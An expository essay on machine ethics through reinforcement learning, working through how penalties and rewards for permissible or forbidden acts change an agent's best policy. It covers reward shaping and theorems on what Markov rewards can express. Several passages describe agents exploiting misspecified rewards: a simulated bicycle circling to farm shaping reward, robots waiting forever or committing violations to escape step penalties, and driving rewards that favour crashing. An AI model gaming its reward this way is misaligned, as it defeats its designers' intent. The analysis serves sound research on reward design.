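# Teaching machines ethics by rewarding permissible actions, and why the reward is hard to specify

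## Reinforcement learning and the idea of rewarding permissible acts

Researchers in machine ethics try to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. Most early systems followed rules written by their designers or learned from examples to tell acceptable acts from unacceptable ones. A newer approach uses reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program receives a number called a reward after each act and gradually shifts towards the acts that bring in more. If the reward depends on whether an act is morally permissible, a program that learns to collect more reward should also learn to behave permissibly. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) argued in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* that this framework is general enough to describe an ideal ethical agent. The learning algorithms are standard, so the moral content has to come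 from the reward.

### How an agent learns from reward

Take a household robot that carries tea from the kitchen to the living room. It can go two ways. The short way leads through a bedroom whose occupant has asked the robot to stay out, and the long way leads through a corridor and then a hall. Researchers usually describe a situation like this as a Markov decision process, which in the definition that Abel and colleagues use has five parts:

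- **States (S)** are the situations the agent can be in: kitchen, bedroom, corridor, hall, living room.
- **Actions (A)** are what it can do. In the kitchen the robot chooses between the bedroom door and the corridor; everywhere else it simply goes on.
- **Transitions, T(s, a, s′),** give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. In this flat every move succeeds. In a real one a door might stick one time in ten.
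- **The reward function, R(s, a),** gives a number for taking action a in state s. Here it is 10 for the step that brings the tea into the living room and 0 for every other step.
- **The discount factor, γ,** lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. Here it is 0.9.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the past matters only to the extent that the present state records it.

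A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the discounted sum of rewards:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The short route takes two steps and the reward comes on the second, so its return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The long route takes three steps and returns 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The best policy therefore takes the short route through the bedroom. The occupant's request makes no difference, because the reward function doesn't depend on it.

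The robot doesn't start out knowing any of these figures. It has to estimate them by walking about, and a classic method for this is Q-learning. The robot keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state and action, its current guess at the return it would get by taking that action and acting as well as it can from then on. After each step it corrects one entry. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook of the field, give the correction as

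Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α, the step size, sets how far each experience moves the guess. The bracket holds the gap between what the step now seems to be worth and what the table had for it before.

Suppose α is 0.5, every entry starts at 0, and the robot tries the bedroom first. Stepping into the bedroom earns nothing and leads to a state with a value of 0, so the entry for that step stays at 0. Stepping from the bedroom into the living room earns 10, which raises that step's entry to 5. On the second trip, the entry for choosing the bedroom door rises to 0.5 × (0.9 × 5) = 2.25, because the step that follows it now has a value. It reaches 4.5 on the third trip and approaches the true value of 9 with more trips. When a problem has too many states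 to list, a neural network estimates the values by the same logic.

### The moral vocabulary

Philosophers classify acts using a few fairly precise terms, most of which can be defined from a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out the traditional scheme, which takes "obligatory" as basic. An act is permissible if it is not obligatory to refrain from it, and forbidden if it is obligatory to refrain from it. The definitions can also start from "permissible", so that an act is forbidden if it is not permissible, and obligatory if not doing it is not permissible. An act that is neither obligatory nor forbidden is optional. Suppose a robot bringing someone tea may not enter the bedroom but may either take the corridor or stay where it is. Taking the corridor is then optional. If staying put is also forbidden, because the person is waiting for the tea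 to take a pill, taking the corridor becomes obligatory.

The scheme sorts every act into exactly one of three categories (obligatory, optional, forbidden), which works only if obligations never conflict. Suppose a child is asleep on the corridor floor and the robot cannot pass without hurting her. All three courses of action are then forbidden. But each is also obligatory, because every alternative to it is forbidden, so each belongs to two categories at once. A reward-maximising agent would still choose the act with the smallest penalty, whether or not anybody had meant the penalties to rank the three.

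Supererogatory acts are good but not required. The usual example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) takes from a 1958 article by the philosopher J. O. Urmson, is a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save others. Urmson objected that the three categories have no proper place for this act, because it is permissible but not obligatory and so falls in the same category as tying one's shoelaces. A reward that depends only on permissibility has the same problem, since it gives both acts the same value.

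### Rules, cases and rewards

Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) write in *Why Machine Ethics?* that engineers are good at building systems for well-specified tasks, but "there's no clear task specification for moral behavior". The two older approaches to machine ethics are ways of coping with the lack of a specification.

In the top-down approach, designers write the specification in advance, as rules or as a moral theory in code. Abel and colleagues describe a system by Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz in which a robot checks a list of conditions before obeying an instruction, including whether it knows how to do the task and whether doing it would violate any normative principle. If it can prove that the goal is unsafe, it refuses. People can read and check such rules and hold the designer to them, but the system cannot reason about or learn a consideration that nobody encoded. Writing more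 rules helps only up to a point. Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics forbids harming a human being, but *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) points out that nobody has yet defined "harm" in general terms for a robot that could be anywhere. Rules can also contradict one another, so somebody has to rank them, and people disagree about the ranking too.

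The bottom-up approach starts from cases. Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, tested an idea from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who denies that morality rests on general principles and had suggested that neural networks might show how people could learn right from wrong without them. Guarini trained a small network on descriptions of Jack or Jill killing someone or letting someone die, with a motive or a consequence attached. Killing to make money was classed as impermissible, for example, and killing that saved innocent lives as permissible. According to Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, the network learned from 22 such cases and then did fairly well on 38 more. At first it accepted a revenge killing that happened to save many innocent people, which Guarini's ethics students had judged unacceptable. It rejected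 the killing only after Guarini added six training cases that combined a motive with a consequence.

This network is a toy, but larger networks can share its kinds of weakness. Wallach notes that if the training cases did not match exactly for Jack and Jill, the network could end up applying different standards to the two. It could not give a reason for any verdict, and Guarini found that revising verdicts was harder than reaching them. *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) analyses a later version of the network, which has a single output that is 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible. In one case it gave −1 although its internal representation of the case lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones. Guarini's interpretation is that several features counted in favour of the act but the fact that it was a killing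 outweighed them, which the output does not show.

Such a classifier's output of 1 or −1 looks a lot like a reward, but using it as the reward in Q-learning is not enough. The classifier takes no actions, whereas a Q-learning agent acts and its actions affect what it faces next, which changes the problem in several ways.

Unlike a classifier, a reinforcement learner is not told which act was right. The textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with chess, a common example. A teacher who could name the best move in every position would be very costly, and often no single move is best in itself because its worth depends on the moves that follow. Much of morality is like this. An agent that looks ahead can learn to avoid situations in which only bad options remain, which a classifier cannot do because it judges each case separately. However, an impermissible act can also earn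 a high return because of the rewards that follow it.

Exploration is another problem. After two trips through the bedroom, the robot's table has 2.25 for the bedroom door and still 0 for the corridor, which it has never tried. If it always took the action with the highest entry, it would never try the corridor. Learning algorithms therefore make the agent act at random some of the time. This is harmless in a board game, but a robot that can discover that the bedroom is off limits only by receiving a penalty there has to walk in on the occupant, probably more than once, before it learns not to. Training in simulation avoids the intrusion, provided the simulation includes the occupant.

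Suppose the designer adds a permissibility reward to the tea-delivery task, a penalty of 5 for entering the bedroom. The short route through the bedroom is now worth 9 − 5 = 4, while the long one is still worth 8.1, so the robot learns to take the corridor. With a penalty of only 0.5, the short route would be worth 8.5, and the robot would still go through the bedroom. If the household later raises the reward for delivering tea from 10 to 100 and keeps the penalty at 5, the short route is worth 90 − 5 = 85 and the long one 81, so the robot goes through the bedroom again. Entering the bedroom is forbidden in all three cases, and Guarini's network would have returned −1 each time, but the reinforcement learner's behaviour depends on how large the penalty is relative to the rest of the reward.

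Tennant and colleagues place the methods of machine ethics on a continuum from fully hand-written to fully learned, and argue for the middle, where a designer states a moral principle and the agent learns how to act on it. A permissibility reward based on an explicit principle falls in this middle range. Unlike a rulebook, it can cope with situations that its designer never listed. But as with other learned methods, the agent needs a great deal of experience, its behaviour comes without guarantees, and it may find ways of collecting the reward that nobody intended.

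### What researchers had tried by January 2024

Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) systematically reviewed this work in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*. They searched seven databases for papers that combined "reinforcement learning" with "machine ethics" or a near-synonym such as "artificial morality" or "value alignment". Of the 605 results, they kept only relevant journal articles, conference papers and book chapters published before 4 January 2024. The number kept is 62 in the review's introduction but 48 in its section on selection. The tables cite 50 different papers, so 48 is probably closer to the correct number. Publications rose steadily from 2020 and peaked in 2023.

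The review lists 22 papers that modify the reward function, 8 that modify the policy, and a handful that change something else, such as the value estimates or the set of available actions. Researchers often added a second reward for ethical behaviour alongside the one for profit or efficiency. Others treated ethics as a constraint, so the agent earned no reward for behaving well but was sometimes penalised for behaving badly. A few required the agent to behave ethically during training as well as after it.

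The review's table lists 11 papers under consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, 12 under deontology, which judges them by duties and rules, and 13 under values taken from human experts. Only 4 are under virtue ethics, which starts from good character and is harder to put into code. These counts should be read with caution because most of the papers never stated an ethical theory, so the reviewers had to infer one. They counted a paper as deontological if it encoded norms explicitly and as consequentialist if it did not, so some papers are in the consequentialist group only by default. Most papers also didn't say who had decided what counted as right.

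The larger gap is in the testing. Vishwanath and colleagues found very few test settings that more than one team had used. The only group of settings that saw much reuse involved sharing resources fairly among several agents. Otherwise, teams built their own small worlds, such as grids with forbidden squares, a version of Pac-Man in which eating the ghosts is unethical, and a game about putting rubbish in a bin instead of throwing it at other people. They generally compared their agent with one that had no ethics, rather than with one built on a rival method. That comparison can show that the reward had some effect, but not that it was a better choice than another reward.

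So the literature up to that date contains many reward functions but hardly any ways to choose between them. The designer of the tea robot would find plenty of precedents for penalising the step into the bedroom, but little help in deciding whether to penalise the step itself or the disturbance it causes, how large the penalty should be relative to the value of the tea, or whose judgement it should follow.

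## Turning a verdict of permissible or forbidden into a number

A moral verdict classes an action as permissible or forbidden, but a reward function has to give a number to every action in every state. A designer who already knows which actions are forbidden must still decide whether to reward the permissible ones or penalise the forbidden ones, how large the reward or penalty should be, and whether the agent receives it after each action or at the end.

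For example, a robot bringing medicine to a patient can get there in two steps, but the first crosses another resident's private room, which is forbidden. A permissible route takes six steps. The robot earns 10 on the step that delivers the medicine, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Without any moral reward, the short route returns 0.9 × 10 = 9.0 and the long one returns 0.9⁵ × 10 = 5.90. The robot can also stay put, which is permissible and returns 0.

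### Penalising the forbidden step

The obvious choice is to subtract a penalty for the step into the private room. A penalty of 1 is too small, since the short route still returns 8.0. The penalty must exceed 3.10, the difference between the two routes' returns, to make the long route better. As with the tea robot, the penalty's effect depends on its size relative to the task reward, so a goal reward of 100 raises the threshold to 31.

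The threshold also depends on the building. If the permissible route took 20 steps, it would return only 1.35, and the penalty would have to exceed 7.65. If something blocked that route, the robot could only wait or break the rule, and the threshold would be 9.0. So a robot with a penalty of 5 respects the resident's privacy on ordinary days but walks through the room when a trolley blocks the corridor. A penalty ten steps away also counts for about a third of an immediate one, so an agent that cannot avoid a violation gains by delaying it.

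One response is to make the penalty larger than anything the task can pay. The medicine robot has at most 9.0 to gain, so a penalty of 10 always suffices. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) proves a general version for a single decision: if the values that the agent's own goals give to the available actions are bounded, some fixed penalty guarantees a permitted choice, and if they can vary without limit, none does. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) advises against penalties for this reason and has the agent estimate violations separately from reward. (A single reward cannot in general rank all policies by a strict priority, as Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*.)

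A penalty meant to rule out a forbidden action can easily be set too small. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a design for self-driving cars, has a penalty proportional to the expected number of people injured and a "Kantian" penalty of −100 for deliberately swerving through a pedestrian to reduce injuries elsewhere. The Kantian penalty is meant to be large relative to any positive reward the car could earn, so that the car never chooses the swerve. But it must also outweigh the injury penalties the car would avoid by swerving. If each injury carried a penalty of −10, swerving through one pedestrian to spare twelve people would total −110 and not swerving would total −120, so the car would swerve.

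A very large penalty can make doing nothing the robot's best policy. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the robot strays into the private room at the start of the long route. A penalty of 1,000 then subtracts an average of 10 from the reward, more than the 5.90 that the delivery is worth, so the best policy is to wait forever, and the patient never gets the delivery. *Trajectory First* (2025) describes the same effect in a simulated button-pressing task. After a sharp increase in the collision penalty, the robots trained with an existing method never touched the button, and their returns fell to nearly zero.

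So any finite penalty implies some acceptable level of risk, and a designer can work out what it is. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) does this by comparing a safe option with a gamble and finding the odds at which both have the same expected reward. With a penalty of 100, waiting and setting out have the same expected reward for the medicine robot when the risk of intrusion is 5.9%, about one intrusion in 17 trips. The designer can then ask the residents whether they would accept that risk.

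Knox and colleagues applied such tests to published reward functions for self-driving cars. Nine of the ten they studied closely had enough detail for the calculation, and seven of those nine gave a higher score to a drive that crashes halfway than to a car that stays parked. Even under the strictest of the nine, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17 and still count as acceptable. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. A penalty chosen this way is fitted to one algorithm and one training set-up, and I see no reason to expect moral penalties to do better.

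A practical reason for lenient penalties is that a beginner penalized heavily for every collision may learn only to stand still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

### Rewarding the permissible steps

Suppose the designer drops the penalty and gives +1 for every permissible step, nothing for a forbidden one, and 5 for reaching the goal. On the long route, the six permissible steps contribute 4.69 and the delivery at the end contributes 2.95, for a return of 7.64. The short route returns 0.9 × (1 + 5) = 5.4. But waiting is also permissible, and a robot that waits forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the best policy never delivers the medicine.

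| Rewards | Short route (forbidden) | Long route | Waiting for ever | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 10, no moral reward | 9.0 | 5.90 | 0 | short route |
| Goal 10, penalty 1 | 8.0 | 5.90 | 0 | short route |
| Goal 10, penalty 4 | 5.0 | 5.90 | 0 | long route |
| Goal 100, penalty 4 | 86.0 | 59.0 | 0 | short route |
| Goal 5, +1 per permissible step | 5.4 | 7.64 | 10 | waiting |

Rewarding permissible steps with 1 and forbidden steps with 0 is the same as rewarding them with 0 and −1, then adding 1 to every step. The added 1 would not affect the robot's choice if every course of action lasted equally long, but here delivery ends the episode and stops further rewards. If the rewards continued after delivery, the scheme would amount to a penalty of 1 for each forbidden step. With a goal reward of 5, the robot would then deliver through the private room, because the penalty would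 be below the 1.55 needed to keep it out. Since the rewards do stop, the robot makes a permissible delivery only if the goal reward is between 9 and about 12.2. It waits if the goal reward is lower and crosses the private room if it is higher.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tests for learning algorithms, isolates the effect in a world of three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them or go to the third, which ends the episode. It should keep moving between the first two if every step earns +1, and go straight to the third if every step earns −1. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found both tendencies in agents that learn by imitating an expert. With positive rewards, the agents continued until the time limit in every environment and failed the task. With negative rewards, in an environment that could end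 in more than one way, they finished sooner but succeeded less often than agents with neutral rewards. The effect can be useful in some cases. *HuMBLE* (2026), a system for robot locomotion, includes a constant positive reward to discourage behavior that ends episodes early.

### After each act or at the end

Penalties don't encourage an agent to loiter, but they give it no incentive to do anything else either. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, call this the inaction trap. When they trained language-model agents on a penalty alone, task success fell to zero in every run. Their method keeps a reward for the outcome and adds a signal for each act that resembles a moral verdict. A rule-checking program subtracts a fixed amount for a violation, such as acting before a required check, and adds a credit when the agent does the check.

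The separate signal for each act helps because the training algorithm compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, a reward for the outcome gives them all the same score, but they may still differ in how many rules they broke. On TerminalBench, a test in which agents type commands into a real computer system, Li and Shi's method cut harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. The agents also issued about three times as many productive commands, so they had not become passive. However, they completed only about a tenth of the tasks with either method, so it is unclear how the penalty would work for an agent that usually succeeds.

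The reward is harder to specify if the judge sees only the finished delivery. The reward can depend only on the present state and action, so the state would have to record whether the robot had been through the private room. The penalty would also arrive one step later, which raises the threshold from 3.10 to 3.44. Alternatively, the designer could withhold the goal reward after any violation. The short route would then return 0, and there would be no penalty to tune. But a robot that had already crossed one private room would lose nothing more by crossing another.

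Ending the episode at the violation has a similar effect. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) uses a survival game in which killing a harmless animal, or in another version cutting too much wood, carries a penalty of 10. The game ends at the first violation under one regime, ends at the fourth under another, and continues despite violations under a third. If the medicine robot's episode ends when it enters the private room, any penalty is enough to deter it, because it can no longer make the delivery.

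Ending the episode at a violation deters the agent only if continuing has positive value. Suppose each step has a penalty of 3, to encourage speed. The long route then returns −8.15, while stepping into the private room, which adds a penalty of 4 and ends the episode, returns −7. The best policy is to commit the violation because it stops the step penalties. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) lets episodes continue after a collision because, in preliminary runs where collisions ended them, a robot trained without the paper's extra safety term came to collide every time. The reward includes a penalty per step, which may be part of the explanation.

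### Why potential-based shaping cannot carry a moral verdict

Knox and colleagues quote a rule from the standard textbooks that rewards should specify what the agent should achieve, not how. Adding rewards that hint at how to do a task is called reward shaping, and it can backfire. Klassen's (2016) slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* describe an experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for moving towards its goal but did not punish it for moving away. The bicycle circled the starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

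Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in the paper that these slides present, found a form of shaping that cannot do this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of T steps, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, and the discounted sum of the extra rewards is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy that starts from the same state gets this amount, so the ranking of policies does not change. The same holds for a task that never ends if the potential is bounded, because γᵀΦ(s_T) then approaches zero as T grows.

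A potential of −10 in the private room and 0 everywhere else does not protect the room. Stepping into it adds 0.9 × (−10) = −9 to the reward. Stepping out adds 10 one step later, which is discounted to 9 at the start. The two cancel, so the short route still returns 9.0 and the best policy still goes through the room.

The theorem covers every choice of potential, so no other choice would help. A moral reward meant to change which policy is best therefore cannot be potential-based, and its designer has to give up the guarantee. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any other added reward may change the best policy. If the episode ended in the room with the potential still at −10, the penalty would remain, but this would break the condition on final states. Both *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in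 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, state this condition.

Shaping can still affect how an agent learns. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose table of values starts at the potentials. Giving the private room a potential of −10 is therefore like starting the agent with a low estimate of that room's value. This may prevent some intrusions early in training, but the effect fades as the agent gains experience.

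Under the textbook rule, the right penalty depends on why crossing the room is forbidden, which can't be determined from the verdict alone. If crossing is wrong only because it tends to wake the resident, the penalty is a hint about how to avoid that, and it would be better to penalise waking the resident. If the intrusion is wrong even when the resident never notices, it is one of the things the reward is supposed to measure, and the penalty ought to change the best policy.

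### Whether a reward can stand for permissibility

In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) argue that a reward is the wrong kind of thing to represent permissibility. They sort moral terms into four main classes. Deontic terms include right, wrong, permissible and obligatory. Evaluative terms include good, bad and better. Fittingness terms, such as justified and appropriate, concern whether a response suits the situation. The last class consists of reasons for and against an act.

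Their argument is that deontic terms do not come in degrees. One act can be better than another but not more permissible. Rewards do come in degrees, so a reward signal cannot express permissibility. It can express an amount of goodness, or a reason for or against an act. Permissibility belongs to acts and policies, and the natural standard for it is the best policy overall: an act is right if it is part of the policy that collects the most moral reward. Their table sets out which terms apply to which parts of a reinforcement learning system:

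| | Deontic | Evaluative | Fittingness | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action in a state, judged locally | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Action in a state, judged globally | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Policy | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Reward signal | no | yes | no | yes |

The first row goes further than the argument. Knoks and Slavkovik call an action good or bad based on its own reward, which is all it has locally. They explain how an action can be right or fitting by referring to the best policy, which is a global standard. They also list a difference between the classes, which is that good and bad depend on the alternatives while right and wrong do not. Right and wrong may be independent of the alternatives under a flat prohibition, since crossing the private room is forbidden whatever else the robot could do. But this doesn't fit obligation, because an act is obligatory when every alternative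 is forbidden. It also doesn't fit their own standard, because which policy is best depends on the other policies.

Although rewards come in degrees, a designer can label actions as permissible or forbidden with just two numbers, 0 and −1. But when the agent adds these numbers up, it introduces comparisons that were not part of the verdict. Two violations count as twice as bad as one, a later violation counts for less than an earlier one, and a large enough task reward outweighs any of them. So a penalty that the agent adds to its task reward cannot express permissibility, because of the addition rather than because numbers have degrees.

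Knoks and Slavkovik want a separate reward function for morality, and with the two labels this works rather well. The long route and waiting both have a moral return of 0, the short route has −1, and the morally best policies are exactly the ones that never enter the room. No exchange rate with medicine is needed to say so. (How the agent should then use the task reward is a matter of how the two are combined.)

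Knoks and Slavkovik themselves point out difficulties with reading rewards as reasons or as goodness. There are usually several reasons for and against an act, but a reward function gives it one number. Reasons also differ in kind, and it is doubtful that they can always be added. The patient's need for medicine and the resident's claim to privacy are both reasons, but neither can be identified from a sum of 5.0.

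### Obligation and supererogation

If actions are labelled only as permissible or forbidden, the robot gets the same moral reward for waiting as for taking the long route, because both are permissible. Now suppose the patient must have the medicine within eight steps. The robot must deliver it and may not wait forever, but no particular moment of waiting is the forbidden one, since the robot can wait for two steps and still arrive in time. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) therefore defines an obligation as a set of action sequences, and the agent complies by following any of them.

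A designer can approximate this with a clock in the state and a penalty for missing the deadline. But if something blocks the long route, the robot faces the same problem as the tea robot with the sleeping child in its way. Crossing the room and missing the deadline are both forbidden, so the robot's choice depends on the relative size of the two penalties. Another option is to give credit for meeting an obligation, as Li and Shi do, but an agent that can make promises could then collect credit by making and keeping trivial ones.

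Supererogatory acts need a third value. Suppose it would be kind, but not required, for the robot to keep the patient company after delivering the medicine. If the only labels are permissible and forbidden, staying has the same value as leaving, so the robot leaves if staying takes any extra time. A bonus of 2 for staying would make it stay, but so would a penalty of 2 for leaving. The gap between the two acts is the same either way, so the behaviour of a robot that maximises reward doesn't show whether staying is a kindness or a duty. The distinction is also lost under Knoks and Slavkovik's standard, because once staying earns moral reward, the morally best policy includes it and leaving is no longer right.

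The bonus for kindness is also added to the same sum as the other rewards and penalties. With the original goal reward of 10, a penalty of 3.5 is enough to keep the robot out of the private room. But if the robot also earns a bonus of 2 when it reaches the goal by either route, the long route returns 7.09 and the short one 7.30. The robot then goes through the private room, because the bonus arrives sooner that way.

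## Which moral requirements a reward function can express

When an agent has only a moral reward, with no task reward to outweigh it, some moral requirements are very easy to express as a reward function. Researchers have proved that others cannot be expressed by any reward function that depends only on the current state and action.

### Judging each act separately

A moral requirement is easy to express as a reward when permissibility depends only on the act and the present state, and every state offers at least one permissible act. The designer gives a reward of 0 for every permissible act and −1 for every forbidden one. Skalse and Abate prove that the optimal policies are then exactly the permissible ones.

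A policy that takes only permissible acts gets a reward of 0 at every step, so its return is 0 from every state. No policy can do better, because no reward is positive. A policy that might take a forbidden act in some state has a negative return from that state, so it is not among the best. This proof doesn't depend on the discount factor or on where each act leads, so the same reward works in any building. It does require that the best policies be best from every state. If the designer compares returns only from the starting state, a policy that would do something forbidden in a room it never enters still counts as one of the best.

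Conversely, whenever a reward function makes a certain set of policies the best ones, a list of allowed acts for each state describes that set completely. This is because, under a given reward function, the highest return that can follow an act depends only on the act and the state, so whether the act is among the best in its state doesn't depend on what the agent does elsewhere. A reward function of this kind therefore can't express a requirement that doesn't reduce to such a list.

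A reward function cannot always express a duty to draw lots. Skalse and Abate note that no reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best policy. Similarly, suppose a hospital has one free bed and two patients with equal claims to it. If choosing between them at random is a best policy, each choice must be a best act, so always choosing the first patient is also a best policy. The designer can avoid this by adding "toss a coin" as a separate action and forbidding the direct choice of either patient.

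### Breaking one promise to keep two

The reward also fails when some state has no permissible act. Suppose the care robot has promised to read to one resident now and to help two others in the next two steps. Reading will drain its battery, so the robot will then break both later promises whatever it does. If it reads, its return is 0 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −1.71. If it breaks the first promise and keeps the other two, its return is −1. The policy with the highest return therefore breaks the first promise, although keeping it was permissible. A larger penalty doesn't change this, because it multiplies both returns by the same factor.

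Many moral views forbid breaking one promise to avoid breaking more later. They treat the duty to keep promises as a constraint on each act rather than a goal of minimising broken promises. Philosophers usually discuss cases involving other people's promises. Baumann, in *Going Algorithmic*, describes a person who could break one promise and thereby enable somebody else to keep two. Many theories require her to keep her own promise anyway. A reward function handles this case well, since it can penalise the robot only for its own violations. But Baumann adds that such theories typically also forbid breaking a promise to reduce one's own future promise-breaking, which is what the robot does.

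One way for the designer to impose the constraint is to give a reward of 0 for violations that the robot can no longer avoid. The robot then reads to the first resident, but it has no incentive to stay out of situations where it must break a promise.

The other is to lower the discount factor, γ. A violation now subtracts 1, while violations at every later step subtract a total of γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), which is less than 1 if γ is below 0.5. The robot then never takes a forbidden act when a permissible one is available, however many violations follow. But it hardly looks ahead. With γ at 0.4, a violation five steps away counts for about 1% of an immediate one, so the robot does almost nothing to avoid distant dilemmas. If the task reward has the same discount factor, a delivery worth 10 on the sixth step is worth only 0.1 at the start.

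### Two applicants who must be treated alike

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies a more general kind of requirement, in which the designer names a set of acceptable policies. This can be any non-empty set of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. A Markov reward function, which depends only on the latest step, realises the set if all the acceptable policies have the same return from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one. Theorem 4.1 of the paper states that in some environments, no such reward function can realise certain sets.

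One example is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. Always going left is acceptable, and so is always going up, right or down. But if a reward function makes always going left and always going up both best, then a policy that goes left in some squares and up in others is just as good, even though it violates the task.

Equal treatment is a moral requirement of the same kind. A housing association's computer system decides on two applicants with identical circumstances, one after the other. It may approve both or reject both, but it must treat them alike. Let a₁ and a₂ be the rewards for approving the first and second applicant, and b₁ and b₂ the rewards for rejecting them. There are four policies:

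| Policy | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Approve both | a₁ + γa₂ | yes |
| Reject both | b₁ + γb₂ | yes |
| Approve only the first | a₁ + γb₂ | no |
| Approve only the second | b₁ + γa₂ | no |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to a₁ + b₁ + γ(a₂ + b₂), and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies have the highest return V, this sum is 2V. Neither unacceptable policy can have a return above V, so each must have a return of exactly V. Any reward that makes both equal treatments best therefore also makes both unequal treatments best.

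Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, under which acceptable policies may have different returns as long as each return is higher than that of every unacceptable policy. This helps with some requirements, such as approving at least one applicant, where a reward of 1 per approval would rank the three acceptable policies above rejecting both. It doesn't help with equal treatment, because the returns of the two acceptable policies must add up to the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones, which is impossible if both acceptable policies have higher returns.

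Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, informally restate the theorem as if every finite environment had such an inexpressible set. This is too strong, because in an environment with a single state, each policy is one action, and a reward of 1 for the acceptable actions and 0 for the others expresses any set.

The theorem matters in practice even though a designer can pick one acceptable policy and reward that. Skalse and Abate confirm that every deterministic policy is best under some reward. For example, with a reward of 1 per approval, the best policy approves both applicants. But the designer has now settled a question that the requirement left open, and there may not be enough housing for both. Skalse and Abate also point out that training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters. Under this reward, approving only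 the first applicant returns 1 and rejecting both returns 0, so training that falls short of the best policy could easily end in unequal treatment.

### Finding a reward or showing that there is none

Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that takes an environment and a set of acceptable policies and either finds a reward function or shows that none exists. It uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards. The weight of each reward is the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with later occasions discounted. The algorithm works as follows:

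1. It lists the "fringe", which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. It computes the weights for all the acceptable policies and all the fringe policies.
3. It requires the acceptable policies to have equal returns and every fringe policy to have a return at least ε lower.
4. It looks for rewards that make ε as large as possible, using linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints.
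5. If the largest ε is above zero, it outputs the rewards. Otherwise no reward function realises the set.

Checking the fringe is enough because changing one state's action at a time can turn any policy into a best one without ever lowering the return. If the constraints hold, the best policies are acceptable, so any such series of changes that starts from an unacceptable policy must pass through a fringe policy with a return at least as high as the starting policy's. For the two applicants, the fringe consists of the two policies that treat them unequally. Adding up the constraints gives 2ε ≤ 0, so the algorithm correctly reports that no reward function meets them.

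The algorithm's running time grows polynomially, but someone has to supply the list of acceptable policies, and 20 yes-or-no decisions produce more than a million policies to sort. The algorithm must also be free to choose any numbers as rewards. Abel and colleagues prove that finding rewards for a given ranking of policies is NP-hard if the rewards must come from a fixed finite list, such as 0 and 1, so no efficient general method is known for that case.

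Abel and colleagues then tested how often a reward function can express a random set of acceptable policies, drawing 200 sets for each setting. The standard environment had four states and three actions, and the standard set had two policies. The tests varied the numbers of states and actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the environment, the number of acceptable policies and how much these policies differed. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward function. The share that had one fell as the sets grew larger and as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues warn that these trends may not hold in other environments. Random sets are also a poor guide to how often reward functions fail to express moral requirements, because whether a moral requirement can be expressed depends on its structure. Many are plain prohibitions, which a reward function can express,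 while the structure of demands for equal treatment rules this out.

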